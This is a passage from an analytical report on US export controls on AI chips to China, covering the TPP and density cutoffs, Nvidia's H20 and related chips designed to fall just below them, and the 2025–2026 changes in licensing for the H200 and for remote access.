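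Huawei could not make enough of these chips, though. ICLE cites an estimate by Gregory Allen of CSIS that the controls held SMIC, China's leading foundry, to the low tens of thousands of advanced wafers a month, when it had planned for hundreds of thousands. In Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race with Relaxed US Controls* (2026), Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when it wrote both rules, said in January 2026 that Chinese chips were still "a couple of generations behind". He credited the controls on chipmaking tools. If he is right, a fixed chip cutoff can maintain the gap only while the equipment controls keep Chinese chipmaking behind.

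Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, by the usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). V3 beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests with about a sixth of the example run's computation. A training run that size would need only about 7,000 chips at the free limit, close to the 6,500 H100s in the table. Better methods had offset almost all of the 6.6-fold gap in little more than a year.

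American developers can use the same better algorithms on faster chips. ICLE adds that engineers who work on reducing the use of computation can't use that time for other work. Better algorithms therefore do little to reduce a *relative* lead like the one Sullivan wanted. They matter much more if the goal is to keep China from ever having a model with a certain level of ability.

A fixed cutoff also needs lasting political support. American companies lose more sales as the gap widens, and once Chinese chips pass the cutoff, the companies can say they are giving up the revenue for nothing. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) argues that chipmakers need worldwide sales to pay for their next products. Estevez answers that they have plenty of other markets.

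The government had faced this problem before. Washington Monthly reports that in the early 1990s, companies needed export licenses for computers above 12.5 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops), about the level of an ordinary PC with an Intel 486 processor. By the summer of 1993, chipmakers were about to mass-produce processors that would raise performance to 200 Mtops. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called static thresholds for supercomputers obsolete. The government raised its supercomputer threshold from 195 to 1,500 Mtops in 1994 and relaxed the controls again in 1996.

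### A yardstick from the 1990s

Before the second change, the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned a study of how to choose such a number. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, proposed a range with two ends:

- The lower bound is the fastest computer that the government can't realistically keep from the countries it worries about, either because those countries already have it or because sellers are too numerous to police.
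- The upper bound is the least computing power that a feared use requires, counting only uses that need more than the lower bound.

A cutoff below this range burdens exporters without denying anything, while one set above it allows the use the controls are meant to prevent. No cutoff can work if the two bounds meet.

Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound for mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. The military uses they found started at around 7,000 Mtops, with another group at around 10,000. They expected the lower bound to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade and wanted the government to recalculate both the lower and upper bounds at least once a year. In their experience, the government put off reviews until industry pressure had built up.

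In January 1996 the government set the cutoff for sales to countries such as China and Russia at 7,000 Mtops for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The military cutoff was below the study's lower bound. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later asked why, and reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that officials could neither explain nor document the choice of 2,000. There is therefore a precedent for BIS not explaining 5.92.

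GAO also criticized the study, finding no empirical evidence in it that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were uncontrollable. GAO's own inquiries suggested that China and Russia could not readily buy anything above 2,000 Mtops from foreign suppliers without restrictions. In a companion report, also called *Export Controls* (1998), GAO found that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had not determined how much computing power particular countries needed for military purposes. Both ends of the range were therefore partly guesswork. The follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded in 1998 that controls were still viable but much weaker than before.

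### Testing 4800 and 1600

On a strict reading, 4800 was already below the lower bound in October 2023. Shops sold the RTX 4090, with a TPP of 5285, and Huawei's chip was at about the same level. Chinese companies were also using H800s, which are three times as fast. BIS told a commenter that it had intended the 2022 controls for key items that China needed but did not make.

The strict reading is too harsh for AI training. In the 1990s the feared use, such as designing an aircraft, needed only one powerful computer, so a single diverted machine could defeat the control. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so a few hundred smuggled ones are little help. The relevant lower bound is the fastest data-center chip that Chinese buyers could keep acquiring in the tens of thousands. Huawei's limited production suggests that this chip was still below 4800 TPP in 2023, but nobody has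 published good enough figures to be sure.

The 1600 cutoff fails the lower-bound test by a wide margin. Huawei's first Ascend 910, from 2019, had a TPP of about 4100, and the RTX 4080, which anyone could buy, has 3120. BIS could not have denied China all chips of that speed, so the cutoff makes more sense as a way to stop buyers from getting around the 4800 cutoff by combining many small chips. Goodman and colleagues had warned that controls could collapse if the industry moved from powerful single machines to uncontrollable building blocks that buyers can combine. AI clusters combine chips in this way, though the best chips are still hard to make.

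The upper bound is harder to apply because training has no minimum chip speed. Developers can use slower chips if they can run enough of them together. For the example run, a limit of 4800 TPP stops only developers who can run fewer than about 21,400 chips together, and a limit of 2400 stops those who can run fewer than about 42,900. If every chip at or above 1600 were unavailable, they would need about 64,300 chips. BIS published no estimate of how large a cluster a Chinese company could build, so there is no official figure to compare these with.

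How well the cutoffs work also depends on which uses BIS feared. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists, among the limits of this kind of control, specialized models that need little computation but have dangerous capabilities. A target-recognition system could be one of them, and neither cutoff would stop a developer from training it. Goodman and colleagues observed that the computing power needed for a fixed task tends to fall as methods improve, so over time the cutoffs do less to restrict any particular military capability. Frontier training runs, however, have grown, and one ten times the size of the example would need 429,000 chips at the free limit.

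## November 2023 to early 2025: chips designed to score just below the cutoffs

On October 24, a week after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its October 2023 rule, Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Nvidia could not design around it. They said the performance density cutoffs would force Nvidia "all the way back to the V100", its data-center chip from 2017. They thought adding blank silicon to lower a chip's density wouldn't help, because the rule accounted for that. They also thought no hardware that passed the rule could run large language models efficiently.

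Sixteen days later, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reversed themselves in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, reporting that Nvidia already had samples of three new data-center chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, and would start mass production within a month. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported the same three names, citing leaked documents and four people familiar with the matter. The launch was then delayed. *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around U.S. export bans*, from Tom's Hardware, describes the H20 arriving in small batches in early 2024, with wider supply expected in the second quarter. Nvidia also made a gaming card for China, the RTX 4090D.

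### Scoring the four chips

A retailer's listing, which Tom's Hardware reproduces, gives the H20 a dense speed of 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits. Both lead to the same total processing performance (TPP), since 296 × 8 and 148 × 16 are each 2368. Nvidia used the H100's die, which measures 814 square millimeters, so the density is 2368 ÷ 814, or 2.91. The same steps give the other scores:

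| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillions per second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Cutoff it stays under | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2368 | 814 | 2.91 | TPP of 2400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 239 | 1912 | 609 | 3.14 | density of 3.2 | 1.9% |
| L2 | 193 | 1544 | about 295 | about 5.2 | TPP of 1600 | 3.5% |
| RTX 4090D (gaming) | 588 | 4707 | 609 | 7.7 | TPP of 4800 | 1.9% |

Each chip scores below a different cutoff. With a slightly higher score, any of the four would have required notifying BIS before a sale to China, but not a regular license. Nvidia seems to have been avoiding the notification.

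Nvidia could have offered China a chip with twice the H20's computing power if it had been willing to notify BIS and risk an objection. A chip on the H100's die with a TPP just under 4800 would have a density of about 5.90, which is below the 5.92 cutoff and therefore in the middle band. Nvidia may have chosen the slower chip because BIS had not published the standard it would use for objecting. Because of that choice, BIS did not get the advance notice of H20 shipments that the middle band was supposed to provide.

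The H20 also shows where the October forecast went wrong. According to a WCCFtech headline from July 2024, it has 41 percent fewer cores than the H100. That cut alone would have left a TPP of about 9,300, so Nvidia must also have reduced the matrix speed of each remaining core to roughly a quarter. The density fell from 19.4 to 2.91 because idle and slowed circuits still count toward the area, so in effect Nvidia did dilute the chip with unused silicon. Reusing an existing die probably also explains how Nvidia had samples about three weeks after the rule came out. Patel and colleagues were nearly right about computing power, since the H20's TPP is only 18 percent above the V100's, but they were wrong that such a chip would be no good for large language models.

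The L20 uses the same AD102 die as the L40, and the density cutoff limited its performance. At 609 square millimeters, the die reaches the cutoff of 3.2 at a TPP of about 1949, only slightly above the L20's TPP. Guru3D's *Nvidia introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations* says Nvidia adjusted the chip to fit the 4800 TPP threshold, but its TPP is less than half of that.

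Guru3D expected the L2 to use AD104, the die design in Nvidia's L4. The L2 has the same memory capacity (24 gigabytes) and bandwidth (300 gigabytes per second) as the L4, but a fifth less computing power. That reduction let Nvidia sell the L2 without the license the L4 needed.

Nvidia switched on 114 of the die's processing blocks for the RTX 4090D, compared with 128 for the RTX 4090, and kept the same maximum clock speed, so the TPP fell in proportion from 5285 to 4707. With 116 blocks it would have been about 4790, still under the cutoff. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* (2024) reports that the card was about 10 percent slower than the RTX 4090 in AI tests, but that owners could overclock it (run it faster than its rated speed) to match the RTX 4090. A 2 percent increase in speed is enough to raise the TPP above 4800, but it doesn't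 change the card's legal score, which depends on the speed the manufacturer claims.

### Why the H20 was good at generating text

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but it has more memory and reads it faster. Except for the NVLink speed, which appeared earlier, the H100 figures below are for the server-board version and come from *H100*, a specification page from Tübingen ML Cloud, a university computing center.

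| | H100 | H20 | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,800 | 2,368 | 15% |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 119% |
| NVLink bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 100% |

Nvidia could restore the full NVLink speed, which it had cut for the H800, because BIS had dropped the interconnect test.

A chip running a language model answers a user in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time and rereads the model's weights from memory for every token. It does very little arithmetic with each weight, so it often spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

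A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. To generate each token for a single user, a chip must read all the weights once, which takes 20.9 milliseconds on the H100 (at 3,350 gigabytes per second) and 17.5 milliseconds on the H20 (at 4,000). It must also do about 140 billion operations, two per weight, which at peak speed take 0.07 milliseconds on the H100 and 0.47 on the H20. The arithmetic time is small next to the reading time on both chips, so the H20 is 19 percent faster.

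A company can serve several users at once, because the chip can use each weight for all of them after reading it once. The arithmetic then grows with the number of users while the reading of weights does not. If a chip can read and calculate at the same time, the slower of the two sets the pace:

| Users served together | H100, time per token | H20, time per token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | 17.5 ms | H20 19% faster |
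| 37 | 20.9 ms | 17.5 ms | H20 19% faster |
| 44 | 20.9 ms | 20.8 ms | about equal |
| 100 | 20.9 ms | 47.3 ms | H100 2.3 times as fast |
| 300 | 21.2 ms | 141.9 ms | H100 6.7 times as fast |

Whether the H20 beats the H100 therefore depends on how a company runs its service. The table leaves out the record of each conversation, which the chip must also read for every token and which users can't share. Long conversations therefore favor the H20. It also has 26 gigabytes left for these records after storing the example model, compared with 10 on an H100. *RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026) describes memory as an increasing bottleneck for running language models, especially reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

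The H20 has no such advantage in prefill. Processing a 4,000-token prompt would take at least 0.28 seconds on the H100 and at least 1.9 seconds on the H20.

Patel and colleagues wrote in November 2023 that the H20, one of the new chips, was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. This figure may be calculated rather than measured, because they published it before Nvidia had begun mass production and it is close to the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* also reports a 20 percent higher peak output for the H20, and a 25 percent shorter wait between tokens when the chip serves few users at once. The H20's higher memory bandwidth alone would shorten the wait by about 16 percent.

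### Tencent's use of the H20

The main public evidence that a Chinese company used H20s for training comes from Tencent. In November 2024, Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a language model whose weights and training code anyone could download. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, examined the code and concluded that Tencent had trained a state-of-the-art model on the H20, a chip the US allowed it to buy.

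Gupta and colleagues narrowed down the hardware from the training script, which uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips. The script also uses a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, which rules out the V100. Finally, it lets chips in different servers exchange data directly, a feature that Nvidia limits to data-center products. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the code fits an A100 or an H100 as well as an H20. They relied on a statement in the project's documentation to identify the chip as an H20.

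That statement may cover less than the whole training run. *The H20 Problem*, an April 2025 report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, points out that the accompanying instructions deal only with fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage in which developers adjust a model already trained on a large body of text. Tencent also had other chips. Gupta and colleagues found that it had acknowledged using A100s for an image model, and that researchers behind a Tencent video game model used H100s. Tencent may well have trained Hunyuan-Large entirely on H20s, but the published evidence doesn't establish that.

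Gupta and colleagues credit the result mainly to software. Tencent built the model as a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its weights for each token, and trained it mostly with 16-bit numbers. Tencent used DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library, to divide the model among many chips. The H20's large memory also helped, because Tencent didn't need a common workaround for chips with little memory. Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers can get around TPP limits with more efficient software.

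The study puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, citing the WCCFtech article, whose headline gives a 28 percent deficit. For training, which depends mostly on arithmetic, a much better guide is TPP, and the H20's is 15 percent of the H100's. At that ratio, a developer would need 6.7 times as many H20s as H100s, rather than the third more implied by the study's figure.

IFP also argued that Tencent might have broken a different rule. BIS restricted exports for use in Chinese supercomputers, which it defined as systems capable of at least 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second (or half as many at 64 bits) in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would meet this definition and take up roughly 15,000 cubic feet. That count assumes the H20's faster 32-bit mode, and in the standard mode it would be about 4,500. Hunyuan-Large reportedly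 took 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train, which would have taken 2,700 H20s four to nine months. IFP considered it likely that Tencent had used a larger cluster. If so, Nvidia could not legally sell the H20 for the kind of cluster where it was most useful for training, even though the chip cutoffs did not cover it.

### Searching for the best chip the rules allow

Nvidia made the H20 by cutting down an existing chip. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, by August Ning and David Wentzlaff, considers what a company could do by designing a chip for the rules from the start. Ning and Wentzlaff identified which chip features the regulations limit and which they don't, then compared how well many compliant designs would run large language models.

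Their best designs beat the baseline, a restricted chip, by 4 percent at prefill and 27 percent at decoding. A larger gain at decoding is to be expected, because prefill depends on arithmetic, which the rules cap, while a designer can speed up decoding by improving the memory system.

The study also found that TPP is a poor guide to real speed unless regulators consider a chip's architecture too. For example, the TPP of Nvidia's H20 is 24 percent higher than the L20's, but the H20 reads memory 4.6 times as fast (4.0 terabytes per second against 0.864), so it could generate text for a single user more than four times as fast.

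In the doctoral thesis *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints*, Ning (2025) observes that the regulations run against normal chip design. Engineers usually try to get the most performance out of the smallest die because silicon is expensive, but under the density cutoffs a company can escape control by getting less performance out of a large die. Ning argues for an "architecture-first" approach, in which regulators start with the features that matter for the use they want to restrict.

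### Raimondo's warning

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo responded to the new chips on December 2, 2023, at a defense conference in California. *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin, 2023) reports her saying that if a company redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line" and the chip let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". She also complained that BIS had a budget of only $200 million. Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China* quotes her as wanting to reach a point with industry where the government could state its national security goal, presumably so that companies would follow the goal as well as the numbers.

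Two days later, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it was following the government's "clear guidelines" and working to offer compliant products (*US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their 'control'*, 2023). Nvidia had a reasonable point, since BIS had published exact cutoffs so that exporters could tell which chips needed a license, and Raimondo was now objecting to chips designed to comply with them.

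BIS did not act for more than a year. When it published corrections to the rule in spring 2024, several news sites wrongly reported that a limit of 70 "weighted teraflops" would ban the RTX 4090D. The limit applied to the 64-bit speed of whole computers, and the card has almost no 64-bit capability. Tom's Hardware made the same mistake but corrected its article after hearing from Nvidia. The chip cutoffs did not cover the H20 either, but the government imposed a license requirement on it in April 2025.

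By then Nvidia had made about a million H20s in 2024 alone, according to IFP, and Chinese companies had ordered roughly 1.3 million more for $16 billion. A million H20s have the combined TPP of about 150,000 H100s and the combined memory bandwidth of almost 1.2 million H100s.

### Whether the training cutoff worked

Some analysts saw the H20 as a sign that the rule was working as intended. In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht set out the best argument for selling the chip, without necessarily endorsing it. According to this argument, the controls were meant only to disrupt China's pursuit of frontier AI, and the H20 does not by itself let a company develop frontier models, so a ban would have extended the policy rather than closed a gap in it.

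RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that if the Commerce Department had fixed its 2022 rule sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train its V3 model on H20s, which have 6.7 times less computing power than H100s, instead of H800s. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which fill 256 servers of eight chips each. Matching their computing power would take about 13,700 H20s in more than 1,700 servers. At the prices Tom's Hardware gives, $280,000 for an H800 server and $200,000 for an H20 server, the cost would rise from about $72 million to $342 million. That is a steep increase, but a large Chinese company could afford it. For a buyer who only wanted to generate text, an H20 server had faster memory than an H800 server and cost 29 percent less.

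Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, written during the later debate over selling China the more powerful H200, makes a similar case. It treats Chinese companies' reliance on inferior hardware or rented foreign chips as evidence that the controls are hindering them as officials intended.

IFP answers that training and running a model are no longer separate. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, and developers train it further based on which ones succeed. Developers also use finished models to write training data for new ones. Both methods require generating a lot of text, which the H20 does well. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 generate still more text after training, because they give better answers when they generate more intermediate steps. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, almost a year after BIS wrote the cutoffs.

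This is a good argument against keeping the 2023 cutoffs unchanged, but a weaker criticism of BIS for choosing them. BIS had said it was worried about training, and in 2023 training mostly consisted of work that an H20 does slowly. But BIS had reason to reconsider memory well before o1, since Patel and colleagues had pointed out the H20's advantage within weeks of the rule.

By early 2025, leaving memory bandwidth out of the cutoffs had also made the rules inconsistent. In December 2024, BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, but only for memory sold on its own. A Chinese company that could not import the memory stacks could still import them inside an H20. IFP proposed that BIS either control any data-center chip packaged with memory that would need a license if sold separately, or add memory bandwidth as a third measure alongside TPP and density. The second option would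 be easier to adjust as chips improved. BIS later included a memory bandwidth limit in its January 2026 license policy, which, according to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, covers only chips with a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

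## April 2025 to December 2026: new limits are set by newer chips

From April 2025, US officials repeatedly changed which AI chips China could buy without changing the cutoffs in ECCN 3A090. They first used private letters, then changed how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews license applications.

### The H20 letter

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send the H20 to China. Five days later, it told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. The government said it imposed the requirement because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold H20s and purchase commitments. AMD now needed licenses for the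 MI308, its chip for China.

As in August 2022, the government told a company its limit by referring to one of its products. But this time the limit was not based on total processing performance (TPP), since the H20's TPP of 2368 is below the cutoffs that apply to it. The control list did not change. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), a law firm summary from the same month, still gives 4800 and 1600 as the TPP cutoffs in paragraph .a.

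The press soon reported that Intel had told Chinese customers it would need a license for any chip that reached one of three numerical limits. The table compares these limits with three Nvidia chips, counting both NVLink and PCIe as interconnect. All figures are in gigabytes per second.

| | Reported limit | H20 | A100 (40 GB version) | L20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1,400 | 4,000 | 1,555 | 864 |
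| Interconnect bandwidth | 1,100 | 1,028 | 664 | 64 |
| Sum of the two | 1,700 | 5,028 | 2,219 | 928 |

These limits do not match the H20 as closely as 4800 matches the A100. The H20 has almost three times the permitted memory bandwidth, but its interconnect is slightly below the limit. The closest match is again the A100, whose original version exceeds the memory limit by 11 percent. One match out of three is weak evidence of how the limits were chosen, and officials published no explanation.

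Nvidia responded as it had in 2022 and 2023. Reuters reported in August 2025 that it was preparing another chip for China, the RTX 6000D, with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, just below the limit of 1,400.

By then the government had partly reversed itself. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had promised to license the H20, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales, though the license requirement remained. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) describes the H20 as approved only in limited quantities by December. Meanwhile, Chinese regulators had banned imports of both the H20 and the RTX 6000D, apparently to promote domestic chips.

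### From the H20 to the H200

In November 2025 the Trump administration decided not to let China have even a reduced version of the flagship chip from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation. The press called this version the B30A. On December 8, President Trump announced that the United States would permit sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. These chips were older but still far above the cutoffs. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It has the same die and therefore the same TPP, about 15,830.

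The Bureau of Industry and Security carried out the decision in a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. The bureau now reviews an application to send a chip to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has both a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The 3A090 cutoffs still determine which exports need a license, and the new January limits affect whether an exporter has a realistic chance of getting one.

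### 21,000 and 6,500 beside the chips

BIS named the chips behind its 2026 limits, whereas in 2022 it had left outsiders to work out which chip the cutoffs came from. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), lists the H200, the MI325X "and similar chips", and the preamble to the rule gives the same two as examples. A summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), also treats the limits as roughly the level of these two products.

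| | Limit | H200 | Margin below the limit | MI325X | Margin below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 21,000 | 15,830 | 25% | 20,920 | 0.4% |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 6,500 | 4,800 | 26% | 6,000 | 8% |

The MI325X almost certainly determined the limits, although the H200 got the publicity. If BIS had wanted to allow only the H200, limits of 16,000 and 5,000 would have been enough. The actual TPP limit, 21,000, is the MI325X's score rounded up to the next thousand. BIS seems to have rounded up so that the chip would be allowed, whereas in 2022 it apparently rounded the A100's speed down so that the chip would be restricted. BIS did not explain the rounding, and the other limit, 6,500, fits the MI325X less closely.

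This choice partly worked against the policy's own aim. Trump had announced sales of the H200 and similar products, but the products covered included a chip with 32 percent more computing power and 25 percent more memory bandwidth than the H200.

The TPP limit also excludes the B30A, but only because BIS counts a chip's highest score across bit lengths. The Institute for Progress estimates that the B30A has about half the performance of the B300, the top Blackwell chip. That would give it a score of about 28,000 at 4 bits, which is over the limit, and 18,000 at 8 bits, which is under it.

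Nvidia would have trouble designing another chip for China to fit the limits, as it did with the A800 and the H20. According to the rule's summary, the new policy covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. An exporter must also show that its total shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China would have no American shipments, and therefore no allowance. The 2022 and 2023 limits did not include these requirements.

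Applicants have to certify several other things:

- Exports will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for the American market.
- The buyer is not a military or intelligence user and will screen anyone who rents the chips remotely.
- A buyer that rents out computing power will not pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

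The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). BIS still presumes denial for shipments from other countries and for Chinese companies' data centers abroad. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia must first bring the chips to the United States, where the government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff. BIS expected the policy to add only about 100 license applications a year, but one application can cover many chips.

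### How the gap went from 23.6 to 3.54

Before the H200 decision, the gap in TPP between the best Nvidia chip and the best one Nvidia could send to China had grown to a factor of 23.6. With the H200, it is 3.54. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated both figures from the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-center chips. They computed each chip's TPP and performance density, applied the successive rules, and compared the highest TPP on the market with the highest exportable TPP for each year.

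The best chip overall was the B300. The published ratios imply that its TPP is about 56,000, based on a 4-bit speed of 14,000 trillion operations per second. That is 23.6 times the H20's 2368 and 3.54 times the H200's 15,830. The 2022 rule would also have left a 3.54-fold gap, because the best chip for China under that rule was the H800, which has the same computing power as the H200.

In calculating these theoretical gaps, Del Sozzo and colleagues assume that the controls prevent all smuggling and that no company beyond the reach of US controls sells comparable chips. They use peak speeds and leave out memory. They also count the H20 as exportable, although Nvidia had needed a license to export it since April 2025. They consider only Nvidia chips, while the January limits fit a faster AMD chip.

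Comparisons of the B300 with the H20 and H200 depend heavily on whether 4-bit arithmetic is counted. The H20 and H200 cannot calculate with numbers shorter than 8 bits, while the B300 does three times as many operations at 4 bits as at 8, rather than the expected two. The Institute for Progress warns that TPP is misleading here because it treats 4-bit and 8-bit operations as interchangeable. In late 2025 the think tank knew of no leading developer that used the B300's extra 4-bit speed to train large models. The last column below therefore uses the B300's 8-bit score of 36,000.

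| Best chip for China | TPP | Gap to the B300 | Gap at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L20 (if the H20 is unavailable) | 1,912 | 29 | 19 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 23.6 | 15 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,830 | 3.54 | 2.3 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,920 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

The drop is nearly the same in both columns because it depends only on replacing the H20 with the H200, which is 6.7 times as fast. The effect of the policy change is therefore easier to measure than the gap.

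Buyers of large clusters care more about performance per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 offered 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, but only 2.57 times as much as the H200.

### Ten times over the threshold, or three

The Institute for Progress writes that the H100 and H200 exceed the current TPP thresholds "by almost 10x". The think tank does not say which threshold it means, but it must have used 1600, since the chips' TPP of 15,830 is 9.9 times that cutoff and only 3.3 times the 4800 cutoff.

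That choice is defensible because, at the H200's density of 19.4, smaller chips of the same design would also need a license until they fell below 1600 TPP. But the H200 has only 3.2 times the TPP of the A100, the chip that BIS originally wanted to stop, and readers could mistake "almost 10x" for a comparison with that chip.

The decision's benefit to Chinese buyers is best measured against the H20 rather than either cutoff. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's computing power but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth, so it helped Chinese developers much more with training than with generating text for a few users at a time.

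### The arguments over the higher limit

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the January rule by saying export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Trump emphasized domestic manufacturing and the benefit to taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In April 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the country, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

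A better argument for a higher limit is that China already makes chips far above 4800 TPP. By the Institute for Progress's figures, the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C, which puts the Huawei chip at a TPP of roughly 12,000, or two and a half times the cutoff. A rule that withholds chips of 5000 TPP from a country that makes chips of 12,000 looks out of date. Del Sozzo and colleagues add that Britain tried and failed to keep its textile machinery from other countries during the industrial revolution, and they see little evidence that gaps produced by export controls last long.

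The argument against selling H200s to China is that Chinese companies make too few AI chips of their own. The Institute for Progress estimated that the AI chips they made in 2026 would have only 1 to 2 percent of the total computing power of those made by the United States. Huawei could not supply enough 910Cs to meet demand in China, so each H200 would add to China's computing power rather than replace a Huawei chip. Huawei also did not plan to release a chip that matched the H200 before the end of 2027.

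Developers can make up for slower chips by buying more of them, so the think tank also compared the cost of whole clusters. It estimated that a Chinese company would pay about 50 percent more for a training cluster of H200s than an American company would pay for an equally powerful cluster of B300s. The estimate assumes 8-bit training and uses cloud rental prices as a guide to purchase prices. If developers learn to train with 4-bit numbers, the H200 would be much worse value.

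For the two countries as a whole, it estimated that American buyers would get 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as Chinese buyers if there were no exports and no smuggling. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce this to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range is wide because it depends on Chinese demand and on how soon developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic. The January rule instead capped sales at half of all American shipments, which still leaves room for hundreds of thousands of chips.

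BIS approved sales on about that scale. The Commerce Department cleared the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, according to a House committee cited in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

Far fewer arrived, because Beijing restricted imports. The first H200s reached China only in August 2026, in limited numbers (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to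 China* (2026).

This outcome doesn't fully fit either side's argument. Huang's argument depended on China letting American companies keep the market. The Institute for Progress correctly expected Beijing to protect Huawei whatever Washington did, but it also expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in large volumes because nothing comparable was available. For most of 2026, China's import policy restricted the supply more than the American TPP limit did.

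### The November 2026 rule

BIS issued its next major rule on November 19, 2026, three days after making it public. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries instead of importing them. The changes it announces include no new TPP or density cutoffs, and Morrison Foerster mentions none in its summary. The rule does amend the part of the regulations that contains the control list, partly because it formally rescinds the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which had added an entry for AI models and which BIS never enforced.

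The old cutoffs for TPP and density now also help decide whether a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia, because the new restriction on data centers applies to chips in ECCN 3A090. An exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will exceed the limit of 12,000,000 TPP for such companies. That limit equals 2,500 chips of exactly 4800 TPP, about 760 H200s, or about 210 B300s. BIS may have started from 2,500 chips at the cutoff, or it may have chosen 12 million as a round number.

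Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between sites, because BIS adds up data centers that are linked to work as one. Operators that already supply Chinese companies with more than the threshold have 90 days to get a license. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users.

### Bills that would put the numbers into law

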